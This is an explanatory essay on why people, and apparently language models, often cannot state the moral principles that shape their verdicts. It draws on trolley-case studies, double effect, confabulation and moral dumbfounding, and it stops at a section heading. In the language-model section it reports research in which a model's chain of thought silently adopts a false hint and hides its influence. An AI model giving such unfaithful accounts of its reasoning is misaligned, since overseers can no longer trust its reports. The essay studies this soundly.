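# Why moral principles that shape judgments often cannot be articulated, in people and in AI models

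## Using a principle and being able to state it

A person's moral verdicts can follow a pattern that the person cannot describe. Psychologists study this by changing a detail in a short invented case and checking whether the verdict changes. Researchers now use similar cases to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models will produce a fluent reason for almost any verdict, whether or not that reason influenced it.

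The usual starting point is a pair of train cases. In the side-track case, Denise is a passenger on a train whose brakes have failed and whose driver has fainted. Five people on the track ahead cannot get off in time, but Denise can turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, Frank stands on a bridge over the track and sees a runaway train heading for five people. Only a very heavy weight would stop it, and the only one at hand is a large man with a backpack, whom Frank can shove into the train's path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put these cases to visitors to a website. Of those who answered, 89% thought it permissible for Denise to turn the train, and 11% thought it permissible for Frank to shove the man.

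The researchers then examined how people who allowed the turning but forbade the shoving explained the difference. They counted a justification as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the two cases and gave that as the basis of the verdicts, however little moral weight the difference might carry. They set aside the answers of 267 of the 597 people, who left a blank or relied on facts that weren't in the stories. Of the remaining 330, 70% gave no sufficient justification. Some wrote answers like "I don't know how to explain it". Others cited the number of lives saved for Denise and the wrongness of killing for Frank, which doesn't explain the different verdicts, since Denise also kills and Frank saves just as many people. Of those who had read moral philosophy, 41% gave a sufficient answer, compared with 27% of the rest. People typed short answers on a web page with nobody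 there to ask a follow-up, so some of the failures may reflect low effort.

### Operative and stated principles

An operative principle is a feature of cases that, when varied alone, reliably shifts someone's moral verdicts. A stated principle is the rule or reason the person gives when asked to justify a verdict. The notion of an operative principle follows Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), who assume nothing about the mechanism behind it in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*. The mechanism could be an unconscious rule or a flash of emotion that the feature triggers.

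A comparison with grammar inspired much of this work. *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) points out that every speaker of English can hear that "Him loves her" is wrong, but few can say why. A baseball fielder likewise runs to the right spot to catch a fly ball without being able to say how. The philosopher John Rawls suggested in 1971 that the sense of justice might be similar, and that an accurate description of it might need principles well beyond the maxims people cite in everyday life. One limit of the parallel, which Hauser and colleagues mention, is that a person who learns of a hidden moral principle may start to reason with it, whereas even linguists do not consult the abstract rules they have discovered when they talk. But the distinction between operative and stated principles does not depend on morality working like grammar.

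Cushman, Young and Hauser tested three principles about harm:

- The action principle: harm caused by acting is worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Giving a patient a lethal injection seems worse than withholding a drug that would have kept the patient alive.
- The intention principle: harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than equal harm foreseen as a side effect. Bombing civilians to break the enemy's resolve seems worse than bombing a military target in the knowledge that just as many civilians will die.
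- The contact principle: harm caused through physical contact with the victim is worse than equal harm without contact. Pushing a man off a footbridge seems worse than pulling a lever that drops him from it.

Denise's and Frank's cases differ in more than one of these respects. Frank touches his victim, needs the man's body to stop the train, and exposes him to a new danger, while Denise redirects an existing one. Comparing the two cases therefore shows that some difference between them affects people's judgments, but not which one.

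### The doctrine of double effect

Philosophers call the intention principle the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits it to Thomas Aquinas, who held that killing an attacker can be lawful if one intends only to save one's own life. The traditional doctrine permits an act with both a good and a bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good effect is weighty enough to justify the bad one. Because of the last condition, which people sometimes forget, the doctrine does not excuse every harm that was foreseen but not intended. For example, it would not excuse a doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine.

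The runaway vehicle example comes from Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which remarks that we have strong intuitions about such cases but cannot easily see the principles involved. In her example, a tram driver can steer away from five workers towards one. She compares him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most of us approve of steering the tram but are appalled by framing the man. The doctrine of double effect offers an explanation based on intention. If the lone worker survived, the driver would not then try to kill him, whereas the judge's plan fails unless the innocent man dies. Foot came to prefer another explanation, that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them.

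Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. A bystander who does nothing injures nobody, so on Foot's account he ought to leave the switch alone, yet it seems he may throw it. Thomson also challenged double effect with a case in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would reach them if the one man's body did not stop it. Hitting him is now part of how the five survive, but Thomson still thought the bystander may turn the trolley.

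So philosophers who share most of the verdicts can disagree about the principle behind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some take the trolley verdicts as proof that the distinction between means and side effects implicitly guides moral judgment, while others deny that double effect can explain why turning the trolley is permissible. Joshua Knobe also found in experiments that people are more willing to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, so the verdict may sometimes explain why people label a result "intended", rather than the other way round.

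### Following, stating, endorsing and grounding

"Knowing" a moral principle can mean any of four things. A person follows a principle if their judgments change when the feature it names changes. They can state it if they can put it into words. They endorse it if they believe, on reflection, that the feature should matter. They can ground it if they can give a deeper reason why it should. A person who meets one of these conditions may not meet the next.

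Most of the people who could not explain their verdicts on Denise and Frank were following some principle they could not state. People can also state a principle they do not endorse, as some participants did with the contact principle in the study by Cushman and colleagues. They recognised that physical contact had swayed them but rejected its influence; one described having been "fooled" and found the view "hard to justify now".

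A person can endorse a moral principle without knowing what justifies it. Thomson, for example, proposed that it is permissible to redirect an existing threat from many people to fewer, as long as the means do not themselves violate a serious right of the few. She found this exemption very plausible but admitted that it was not clear to her why there should be one.

A person's endorsement of a principle can also be less settled than it sounds. In *The Philosopher in the Theater*, Cushman and Greene describe a test of about 280 people with graduate degrees in philosophy. Those who judged a switch case before a push case were about 30% more likely to endorse double effect afterwards than those who judged them in the opposite order. The order mattered just as much among ethicists with doctorates.

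The abilities also do not always build on one another. Someone can sincerely hold that only the number of lives counts and still recoil from pushing the man, in which case they endorse a principle that their own verdicts do not follow.

An interviewer needs to know whether a question tests the ability to state a principle or to justify it. To answer "Why did you judge these two cases differently?", a person has to state the principle. The same person may have no answer to "Why is killing worse than letting die?", even though they know they based their judgment on that difference. Cushman and colleagues raise this point about research on moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a moral verdict while admitting that they have no reason for it to offer.

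### Confabulation, honest error and lying

Introspection is trying to learn about your own mind by attending to it directly, as you notice a headache. It is supposed to give privileged access, meaning information about your own states that an outside observer of inputs and outputs lacks. If introspection does not reach the process behind a judgment, people can still answer questions about that process by guessing from what would usually make someone judge that way, and they can mistake the guess for a memory.

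A confabulation is a false account of one's own reasons that, unlike a lie, is given without intent to deceive. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers a slightly wider definition, in which the account only has to lack support in the relevant evidence, because an unsupported account may happen to be true.

Bortolotti distinguishes confabulation from honest error and poor justification by imagining three people in an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson, who asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings. All three choose the pair on the far right and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia believed it was the brightest and chose it for that reason, so she makes an honest error about the stockings but correctly reports why she chose them. Roberto confabulates, because the pair's position influenced him without his realising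 it and he now thinks he chose it for its brightness. Position also influenced Swati, but when asked why she chose the pair, she takes this as a request for a good reason to choose it. She offers a poor justification and does not claim to report what caused her choice.

Since all three say the same thing, we cannot tell from their words alone which of them is confabulating. The same difficulty arises in moral cases. In the train study, Hauser and his co-authors discounted added assumptions, such as the idea that the five would hear the train and escape. A participant who believed this while judging made the same kind of mistake as Sylvia, while one who thought of it only when explaining the judgment was in Roberto's position.

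Post hoc reasoning, in which people look for grounds for a verdict they have already reached, can arrive at the truth. Cushman and colleagues suspect that people discover the contact principle this way. They judge the cases intuitively, then compare them and notice what made the difference. Stating the principle correctly is therefore weak evidence that a person consciously applied it when judging. Cushman and Greene report a brain-imaging study that supports a similar conclusion about the action principle, which people state easily. A brain region associated with the deliberate use of rules was most active in people who condemned harmful omissions. If people had been applying a rule that excuses omissions, the region should have been most active in those who excused them.

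### Verdicts and explanations from a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text and then writes roughly a word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes how likely each possible next piece is given the text so far, and one of these pieces is added to the text. If a user describes Frank's case and asks for a one-word verdict, the model can answer "no" without writing any reasoning. With a chain of thought, the model writes out reasoning before the answer. It then computes its verdict from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the verdict, though it may not. If the user later asks for an explanation, the model writes it in the same way, from text that now includes the case and the verdict.

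*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a model's stated reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. A model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Its chain of thought typically works out the third side, 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30. If the prompt also contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32, the model may copy the wrong sum into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the hint.

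Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's explanation reflects what produced its answer. For Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another. It need not list every internal computation, but the answer must depend on the steps it gives. Barez and colleagues also ask for sound reasoning, though they grant that this is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly and an explanation that accurately reports its bad reasoning is still faithful.

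*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that an explanation can be coherent and persuasive and still miss what influenced the output. Since nobody can observe the decision process directly, researchers rely on proxies, and different proxies can give different results. One proxy is the counterfactual case, in which researchers change one or more features of a case to see whether the verdict changes. If a model condemns Frank "because he pushed the man", a tester can have Frank pull a lever instead. If the model still condemns him, that counts against the explanation, although the model might have had a second reason that was enough on its own.

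An unfaithful explanation looks much like a confabulation, but "confabulation" implies that the speaker sincerely believes the account. Whether models believe anything is an open question, and we can test faithfulness without answering it. Models also do not follow the usual order of the four abilities. A model that has learned from philosophical texts can recite the doctrine of double effect and the standard objections to it, but this is very little evidence about whether its own verdicts depend on the distinction the doctrine draws.

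For both people and models, we can ask why the principles that shape verdicts differ from those offered in their defence, and what we can learn from the explanations they give. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that real introspection is unlikely in models, because a model's explanation comes from the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process ran. This argument is based on how the systems work, and it does not rule out that explanations are informative in some other way. However an explanation is produced, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing its faithfulness by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do in related cases.

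## Pairs of cases that differ in one feature: the test of three principles of harm

Denise's and Frank's cases differ in several ways at once, so Cushman and colleagues wrote pairs of cases that differ in only one. They used 18 pairs, six for each of the action, intention and contact principles. If people judge the two cases in a pair differently, the feature that varies affects their judgments, and researchers can then ask whether people can name it. Cushman and colleagues thought research on moral dumbfounding had asked people for reasons without first establishing what their verdicts depended on.

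### Evan, Frank, Jeff and Dennis

In four of the cases, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people:

- Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge. The boxcar hits the man and slows down, which saves the five.
- Frank pushes the man off the footbridge himself, with the same result.
- Jeff could pull a lever to stop a man from dropping off the footbridge. He leaves it alone, the man falls, and his body slows the boxcar.
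- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track. Pulling it also drops a man off a footbridge onto the side track, where the boxcar hits him.

Evan's case forms a pair with each of the others. Evan and Frank both use the man to slow the boxcar, but only Frank touches him. Evan causes the man's fall, whereas Jeff allows it. Evan and Dennis each kill a man by pulling a lever, but Evan needs the man's body to slow the boxcar, while Dennis's plan would work just as well if the bridge were empty.

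Subjects rated each act or omission on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") through 4 ("permissible") to 7 ("obligatory"). On average, they rated Evan's act 1.07 points higher than Frank's, 0.70 points lower than Jeff's omission and 0.50 points lower than Dennis's act. So contact (1.07 points) made about twice as much difference here as intention (0.50 points).

The Evan and Dennis cases aren't perfectly matched, because Dennis diverts the boxcar and Evan doesn't. That difference may matter to some people, as it did to Thomson. But each principle had six pairs with different stories, so a flaw in one pair matters less.

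The subjects were volunteers who visited the researchers' website. Their average age was 37, most lived in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom, and a quarter had studied moral philosophy. Each rated 32 cases, including two controls in which five people die although the character could have saved them without sacrificing anything. The researchers excluded anyone who judged this permissible and anyone who answered a case in under four seconds. The average ratings of the remaining 332 people differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in every pair except Rubble, a contact pair.

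### What people said about their verdicts

In the last part of the session, the researchers showed each subject up to five pairs again, with the two cases side by side and a reminder of which one the subject had judged more permissible, and asked for a justification. They asked only about pairs in which the subject's ratings fitted the principle, so a person who had rated Evan's act above Dennis's did not have to explain why.

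This produced 591 justifications. The researchers removed 65 that made no sense or came from people who had misunderstood a case or the task, which left 526. Cushman and a colleague who knew the research sorted them with five codes, and Young settled their disagreements. A justification could receive several codes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%. Kappa measures how much the two coders agreed beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

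| Code | What the subject wrote | Action | Contact | Intention | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Named a factual difference that could account for the verdicts | 81% | 60% | 32% | 0.77 |
| Failed | Offered a principle that did not fit their own verdicts | 6% | 10% | 16% | 0.32 |
| Uncertain | Admitted not knowing how to justify the verdicts | 5% | 4% | 22% | 0.78 |
| Denial | Said that they now saw no moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% | 0.67 |
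| Alternative explanation | Relied on facts that were not in the story, or reported a slip such as clicking the wrong button | 10% | 32% | 29% | 0.69 |

An answer counted as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the two cases that fitted the person's ratings, and 95% of the sufficient answers named the principle being tested. People who did not name the principle hardly ever found another difference that fitted.

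The coders agreed well on which answers were sufficient, so the contrast between 81% and 32% does not depend on one person's reading. They agreed much less on which answers had failed. Their overall agreement on that code was 89%, but two people who rarely use a code will agree most of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.32, and Cushman and colleagues advise caution about the code. The figures of 6%, 10% and 16% for failed justifications are therefore the least reliable in the table.

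In 60% of the answers about contact, subjects stated the contact principle, but that does not mean they justified it. Many subjects disowned it. In 13% of the answers they denied that there was a moral difference between the cases, and in 32% they attributed their judgments to an added fact or a slip. For the action principle, these figures were only 2% and 10%. So people could state the contact principle almost as readily as the action principle, but they were about as reluctant to endorse it as they were to endorse the intention principle.

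The researchers take this reluctance as a sign that people had not applied the contact principle consciously. They argue that it would be strange to reason from an explicit rule and then disown it when asked for a justification. That is plausible, but people sometimes change their minds when they see two cases side by side. Someone might have thought "pushing a man is worse" while judging Frank, then given up the idea after comparing his case with Evan's, which involves a lever, and the coded justifications would show only the later view.

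### Ned and Oscar

Hauser and colleagues also tested the intention principle on its own, in the study that included Denise and Frank. About 5,000 people from 120 countries, most of them English-speaking, visited the website between September 2003 and January 2004. Each judged three dilemmas and a control case. For the main comparisons, the researchers used only the first case each person saw, so that no earlier case could influence the answer.

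Ned is walking near the tracks when he sees a train heading for five men. He can throw a switch that temporarily diverts the train onto a side track, where a heavy man is standing. Hitting him will slow the train enough for the five to escape. Oscar's situation is the same, except that a heavy object on the side track will slow the train, and a man is standing in front of it. Ned's plan works only if the train hits the man, whereas Oscar's would work even if the man weren't there. Both men throw a switch to redirect a train that was already a threat, and neither touches anyone.

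Of those who answered, 56% found it permissible for Ned to throw the switch and 72% for Oscar to do so. This 16-point gap is far smaller than the 78-point gap between Denise and Frank.

The researchers then needed people who had judged the two cases differently, to ask them why. Within a single session, only 5.8% did so, presumably because the stories looked so alike. They therefore wrote to people who had seen just one of the two cases and had either forbidden Ned's act or allowed Oscar's. On average 20 weeks after their first answer, 207 people judged the other case, and 68 of them ended up allowing Oscar's act but forbidding Ned's. Of these, 45 left the question blank or brought in assumptions from outside the story, according to at least one of the two coders. Three of the remaining 23 (13%) gave a sufficient justification, but with so few people the true figure could lie anywhere between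 2% and 34%.

The two studies count differently, so their percentages are hard to compare. Hauser and his co-authors (2007) set aside answers that relied on added facts, while Cushman and his co-authors (2006) kept them in the total. If we remove all the alternative explanations from the 2006 results, the share of adequate explanations for the intention principle rises from 32% to at most 45%. If we keep every discarded answer in the 2007 results, the share falls to 3 in 68, or about 4%, for Ned and Oscar, and from 30% to about 17% for Denise and Frank. With either method, fewer than half of the people who drew the distinction explained it adequately.

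Hauser and colleagues offer a second argument that people don't apply the intention principle consciously. If they did, those who had met it in moral philosophy should use it more, yet people with and without such a background were about equally likely to judge Ned and Oscar differently in one session. This is weak evidence, because hardly anyone did so. In people's first answers, the gap between the two cases was 25 points among those with some exposure to moral philosophy (53% allowed Ned's act and 78% allowed Oscar's) and 13 points among the others (57% and 70%). Some people may well have learned the distinction from books and applied it knowingly, although this is one of many comparisons that the data allow.

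### How many of the verdicts were noise?

In both studies, researchers asked people for reasons only when their verdicts fitted the principle. But someone who sees no moral difference between two cases, and would rate both at about 3.5, may give one a 3 and the other a 4 by chance. About half the time, this difference will fit the principle, and the researchers will then ask the person to justify a distinction they never saw. "I don't know" would be an accurate answer. So would "I must have clicked the wrong button", which the coders counted as an alternative explanation, or "there is no difference", which they counted as a denial.

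We can estimate how common this might have been from the averages and standard deviations in the 2006 study, if we assume that the differences between people's two ratings follow a normal distribution and round each difference to a whole point. In the Chemical pair, which tests the intention principle, the average difference was 0.24 points and the standard deviation was 1.51. About 43% of the distribution lies above 0.5, which rounds to at least one point in the predicted direction. Another 31% lies below −0.5, which rounds to at least one point in the opposite direction, and the rest are ties. So of the people who rated the two cases differently, only about 58% (43 out of 74) conformed to the principle, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. In the Burning pair, which also tests intention, the average difference was 1.12 and the standard deviation was 1.58, and the same calculation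 gives about 81%.

Real ratings probably included more ties than a normal distribution implies, but allowing for this hardly changes the result for Chemical.

Suppose that everyone who went against the principle did so by chance, and that chance verdicts go in either direction equally often. This assumption is pessimistic, since some people may have had real reasons for the opposite verdict. Under it, 31 of every 43 conforming verdicts in the Chemical pair, or nearly three quarters, would also be due to chance. In the Burning pair, the share would be less than a quarter. But Burning was the exception among the intention pairs. In the other five, the average difference was only about 0.3 points.

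Cushman and colleagues ran two analyses that bear on this worry. In the first, they calculated the share of answers with each code for each of the 18 pairs, then compared the three principles while controlling for the size of the difference in ratings. The principles still differed on all five codes, which is fairly reassuring. However, 18 pairs are not many for such an adjustment, and the analysis controlled for the average difference but not the spread around it.

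A simpler comparison leads to the same conclusion. The average difference in ratings was almost the same for the contact pairs (0.47 points) and the intention pairs (0.46 points), and the calculation above implies that roughly 65% of the people who rated the cases differently conformed in both groups. If noise explained why people failed to justify their verdicts, they should have failed about equally often for contact and intention. But on average, 59% of justifications were sufficient for the contact pairs and only 30% for the intention pairs, so something other than noise must make the intention principle harder to state. The comparison with action is less clear because the action pairs had an average difference of 0.89 points and so probably contained less noise.

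The second analysis tested whether the alternative explanations were honest reports of slips and misreadings. If they were, they should have been equally common whichever principle a pair tested. The researchers calculated them as a share of all the pairs people had judged, instead of a share of the justifications. People gave them for 5% of action pairs, 9% of intention pairs and 9% of contact pairs. The researchers conclude that some of the alternative explanations were confabulations, which people produced because they could not justify their judgments.

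The word "some" matters here. Even if we accept all the alternative explanations for action pairs as honest, the same rate of honest explanations would account for only five of every nine given for the other two principles, leaving about four in nine that need another explanation. The test also applies only to slips that people report and facts that they add, so it can't detect a rating that wavered between 3 and 4 without the person noticing.

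The ranking of the three principles is therefore more secure than the percentages. On the pessimistic assumption, chance produced more than half of the verdicts people had to justify in the intention pairs. If people cannot explain a difference they never saw, the 32% who gave a sufficient justification might be most of those who really followed the principle, but the contact results make this unlikely. On the same assumption, chance also produced about half of the contact verdicts, yet 60% of the answers were sufficient, so some people must have named contact even though it had not influenced them. People who see two stories side by side can spot an obvious difference whether or not it affected their ratings.

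Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by also questioning people whose verdicts went against the principle, or by having people rate each pair twice and asking only about differences that recurred. The researchers who recontacted people about Ned and Oscar did neither. They wrote only to those whose first answer was compatible with the predicted pattern, so we can't tell how many of the 68 had simply changed their minds over 20 weeks.

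### Does the effect of intention replicate?

Whether people can state the intention principle is interesting only if they follow it. The large gap between judgments of Denise and Frank appeared again when about 6,800 new participants judged the two cases. Of these, 71% allowed Denise to turn the train and 17% allowed Frank to shove the man. But the cases differ in physical contact as well as intention.

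*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants that compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect. In studies where each person rated both kinds of case, the ratings differed by 0.71 standard deviations when only the harm used as a means involved personal contact, and by 0.24 when the cases did not differ in contact. Studies that gave the two kinds of case to different people showed a similar drop, from 0.99 to 0.41.

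Feltz and May list two studies of cases like Ned's and Oscar's in which the same share of people allowed both acts, 89% in one study and 77% in the other. They think that the effect of intention is small but real, and that such studies were probably too small to detect it. A much larger replication supports their view. Of 7,923 people, 53% allowed Ned's act and 64% allowed Oscar's, a gap of 11 points compared with 16 in the original study.

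People judge harm used as a means more harshly than harm caused as a side effect, but Cushman (2014), in *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls the difference "Lilliputian" and puts it at about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale once other differences between the cases are removed. In one of his examples, a pilot must race his boat to five drowning swimmers and will lose his passenger on the way. In one version, the sudden acceleration throws the passenger off as a side effect. In the other, the passenger's weight is slowing the boat, so the pilot accelerates to throw him off. People judge the second version a little more harshly. In ordinary judgment, unlike in the philosophical doctrine, harming someone as a means is one influence among several and seldom decides the verdict alone.

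This affects how to interpret people's failure to state the principle. Feltz and May consider the possibility that people care mainly about the combination of personal contact and harm as a means. If so, many people who cannot explain their verdict on Frank have no separate rule about intention to report. Feltz and May also consider whether people care about the distinction between means and side effects, and contact only helps them notice it. Their data fit both readings. They think the distinction probably has some influence of its own, because a small effect remains when contact is absent.

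### Offering people the principle

Far fewer researchers have retested whether people can state the principle. In his 2014 review of the subject, Cushman still cited the 2006 study as the evidence on this point.

Hauser and colleagues argued that even if people did better when choosing a principle from a list, this would prove little. They might be reasoning post hoc, picking whichever principle fit the verdict they had already given.

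*Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (Ziano, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a real risk. The study repeated part of a 2002 experiment by Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron, testing 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online. In one story, X controls the waiting list for organ transplants and decides to break the rules to stop a former alcoholic, Y, from getting the next liver. X can either lower Y's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20 points. Participants said which was worse. They then compared the options on several features, including directness, intent and appearance, and said whether each feature made one option more immoral.

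On average, people thought it somewhat worse to lower Y's score. Their verdicts also correlated with the features they accepted as reasons, including intent. Among the Americans, the correlation between verdict and intent was 0.36 when they counted intent as a reason and 0.17 when they did not. Yet X intends to keep Y from getting the liver in both options, so people who found more intent in one were relying on a difference that is not in the story. Directness, appearance and the distinction between acts and omissions also correlated with the verdicts when people accepted them as reasons, so we cannot tell from the answers which feature, if any, influenced the verdicts. Ziano and colleagues note that their evidence on reasons is only correlational.

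Researchers can also state the principle in plain words and ask people whether they agree with it. The order effect among philosophers that Cushman and Greene describe came from such a question. At the end of the experiment in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked whether using one person's death as a means to save several others is morally better, worse or the same as causing the death as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who had judged a switch case first endorsed double effect by answering "worse", compared with 46% of those who had judged a push case first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of cases, about moral luck, to encourage or discourage different verdicts, the figures were 70% and 28%.

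The answers of people without philosophical training were unrelated to the order of the cases. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them saw no connection between the abstract question and the trolley stories they had judged much earlier. If so, they failed to recognise a principle that described their own verdicts even when they read it. That would be stronger evidence of a gap than being unable to state the principle. But the experiment did not test whether people saw the connection, and someone who saw it could still have a settled opinion that the order of the cases would not change.

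A follow-up paper, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), reports the reverse pattern for the action principle. The order of the cases influenced whether non-philosophers endorsed the principle, but not whether philosophers did. This fits the idea that ordinary people connect the action principle, but not the intention principle, with their verdicts. The support is thin, however. Schwitzgebel describes the action results as messy because the order effects in the two sets of action cases ran in opposite directions, and the 2015 paper calls the evidence on endorsed principles tentative.

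The philosophers in these experiments could presumably state the doctrine of double effect easily, and many had taught it. But in the 2015 experiment, with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics, the order of the cases influenced the philosophers' verdicts at least as much as the other academics'. The effect was no smaller among specialists in these issues, or among people who had to wait 15 seconds and consider other versions of the case before answering.

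## Interviews that challenge every reason: moral dumbfounding

In the paired cases, researchers asked people to name the feature that had changed their verdict. In research on moral dumbfounding, an interviewer instead describes a single act, asks whether it is wrong and why, and then argues against every reason the person gives. Some people run out of reasons, admit it, and still condemn the act.

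The experiment behind the term is famous, but no journal published it. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) released *Moral dumbfounding* in a report series of the psychology department at Lund University in Sweden. Later papers usually list Jonathan Haidt as its first author, and many cite it as an unpublished manuscript. Haidt used the result to support his social intuitionist model, in which moral judgments come mainly from quick intuitions.

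### The original interviews

About 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia went through five tasks. One was the Heinz dilemma, a standard story in moral psychology about whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The researchers expected it to prompt ordinary reasoning and used it as a comparison.

The researchers designed the acts in two other stories to be shocking but harmless. In one, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a donated human cadaver. In the other, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday in France, decide to have sex. Julie is on the pill and Mark uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They keep it secret, and the experience brings them closer.

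The last two tasks tested intuitions outside morality. The experimenter dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and invited the students to drink the juice. He also offered them two dollars to sign a paper selling him their soul, with a note at the bottom saying that the paper was not a binding contract.

In each task, the interviewer recorded the student's answer and reasons, then argued for the other side. When students condemned Julie and Mark, he mainly argued that the act had harmed nobody and that being disgusting doesn't make an act wrong. The students then rated how confused, irritated and confident they felt, and how much they had relied on reasoning or on a gut feeling.

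The share of students who said it was OK for Julie and Mark to have sex rose from 20% at first to 32% by the end of the session, a change of about four people in this small group. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) quote these figures in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* and take them to imply a dumbfounding rate of 68%. That rate is an upper limit, because it includes anyone who still condemned the act and still had a reason.

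The researchers also counted how often students made "unsupported declarations", such as "It's just wrong to do that!", and how often they admitted that they thought the act was wrong but couldn't explain why. Both kinds of remark were rarest in the Heinz dilemma. Students made significantly more declarations about Julie and Mark than about Heinz, and significantly more admissions about Julie and Mark, the cadaver and the sale of the soul.

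*Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of university lecture slides from 2025–26, stresses the importance of the comparison with Heinz. A determined interviewer can probably wear people down on any subject, so the number of admissions for one story means little by itself. If the same interviewer gets fewer admissions about Heinz, something about the other stories must explain the difference. A lack of reasons is only one possible explanation. The Heinz story sets a theft against a life, which gives students arguments for both sides, and they may find it less embarrassing to discuss than incest.

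### Being unable to defend a principle

A person who condemns Julie and Mark "because it's incest" has named a feature of the story that explains the verdict. If researchers had paired the story with one in which Julie and Mark were unrelated friends, almost anyone who condemned only the siblings could have named the difference. Hauser and colleagues would have counted that answer as sufficient.

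The interviewer in the dumbfounding experiment asks what makes incest wrong and has a reply ready for the usual answers. People who get stuck here follow a principle against incest that they can state and endorse but can't justify. People who couldn't explain their verdicts on Ned and Oscar couldn't even state the principle they were following. Dumbfounding about incest is therefore not evidence that people are unaware of the principles behind their verdicts.

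Anyone asked to justify each reason they give will eventually have no more reasons to offer. Someone who condemns an act because it causes suffering, for example, may have little to add when asked why suffering is bad. Björklund and colleagues take rationalism to imply that people should not keep a judgment without reasons, but a rationalist can allow that some principles need no further support.

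For this reason, Royzman and colleagues object to treating "It's just wrong" as a sign of dumbfounding. In one of their interview studies, six people began with such declarations. When the interviewer asked them to elaborate, all six argued from the rule that incest is inherently immoral, so this case of incest was immoral too. In another of their studies, people who had written such declarations were more likely to agree four weeks later that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it harms nobody.

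Royzman and colleagues raise a similar objection to the cockroach task. Finding a drink revolting is a good reason not to drink it, but the experimenters counted students as dumbfounded if they still refused the juice after hearing that the cockroach was sterile.

### Did people believe that nobody was harmed?

The interviewer could rule out harm as a reason only if people accepted that there was none. To test whether they did, Royzman and colleagues had 24 undergraduates read the story and rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (83 on average). They were much less willing to believe that the siblings would never do it again (37), that their relationship would not suffer (25), or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one of the four statements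 below 40.

An interviewer's counterarguments might dispel participants' initial doubts, so Royzman and colleagues ran a second study in which they interviewed 28 other undergraduates, following the original procedure with some changes. The 21 who condemned the act chose their reasons from a printed list of five, such as "it will harm them emotionally" and "it could have harmed them emotionally", and could add their own. They could also choose a sixth statement, that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong.

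The interviewer then reminded them of the precautions Julie and Mark had taken and told them to assume that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they listed fell from 2.04 to 0.28. Of the 21, 15 chose the statement that they had no strong reason, 13 of them after hearing the counterargument. Many looked or sounded confused. By the usual signs, most of the group were dumbfounded.

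Yet when the interviewer asked what they actually believed, all 21 said they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences, and 19 said they couldn't believe the relationship would be unharmed. They had also dropped reasons that the interviewer hadn't rebutted. An act that caused no harm may still have risked causing some. Of the ten people who had appealed to a moral rule, seven also eventually chose the statement that they had no strong reason, although the interviewer had talked only about harm.

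The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 people, and all agreed they had been wrong to give up their reasons. Six couldn't explain why they had done so. Most of the others said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

These people had reasons but said they had none, which is the reverse of confabulation. However, the interviewer had told them to bear in mind that there was no harm, and nobody knows whether the wording in 2000 was as restrictive. The later retractions also came under pressure, just after the interviewer had pointed out a contradiction. People's answers about what they could believe are better evidence, because they came before that challenge and went against what the interviewer had been saying.

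People may come to believe that an act is harmful only after judging it wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept that people who see an act as wrong tend to infer quickly that it does harm. They reply that a person who sincerely believes an act is harmful has a reason to condemn it, wherever the belief came from. Such a person does have a reason, but the belief may not have produced the verdict.

### Excluding everyone who has a reason

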